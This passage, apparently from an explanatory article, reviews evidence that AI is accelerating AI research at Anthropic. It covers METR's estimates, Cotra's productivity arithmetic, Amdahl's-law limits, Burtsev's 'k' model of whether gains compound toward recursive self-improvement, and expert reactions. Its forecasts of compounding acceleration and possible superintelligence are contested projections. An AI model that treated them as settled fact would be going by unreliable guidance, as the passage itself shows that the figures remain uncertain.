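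Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and thought that most of the current acceleration was due to AI. But CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training.

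Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. The growth of computing power had not sped up, so algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' work must go about four to nine times as fast. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra guesses that researchers' work is now going about ten times as fast.

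Staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, which fits Cotra's guess. But the figure comes from informal polls and interviews. METR (2026) judged that a staff survey Anthropic relied on in an earlier risk report provided little evidence, partly because of the survey's size and framing.

Cotra's calculation also depends on how far extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, and she assumes that it always can to some extent. Under Amdahl's law, if experiments take half the time and AI can't shorten them, even infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace of discovery, the bottom of the range she needs. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well thinking can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that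 physicists at Los Alamos who thought twice as fast would not have finished the atomic bomb in half the time, because the project also had to produce uranium and plutonium.

### From a faster pace to a rising one

In Burtsev's model, k depends on how much a better system could help research, what share of that help survives testing and reaches the next system, and how much harder the next discovery is. Suppose one step of progress could raise research productivity by 30%, half of that gain reaches the next system, and the step makes further discoveries 20% harder. Then k is 15 divided by 20, or 0.75. If a company raised that share to four-fifths, k would rise to 1.2 with no change in how capable its AI was. Burtsev warns that fast progress does not prove that k is above 1, because more money or computing power can speed up research without changing k. Also, k can cross 1 before anyone sees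 an acceleration.

To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to follow several generations of models. The benefit of each improvement to the next will shrink if k stays below 1 and nothing else changes, and grow if k is above 1. METR's data cover only about a year of faster progress. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check this against the evidence that Anthropic removed. Cotra writes that simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but whether it compounds is still in question.

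METR's findings surprised some specialists. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% this year. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the removals, saying the details could help others go faster, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

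The *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November notes that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. These decisions may be the most important part of the work, and if AI speeds up everything else, they will take up a growing share of the time, as Licklider's remaining 15% would have done.
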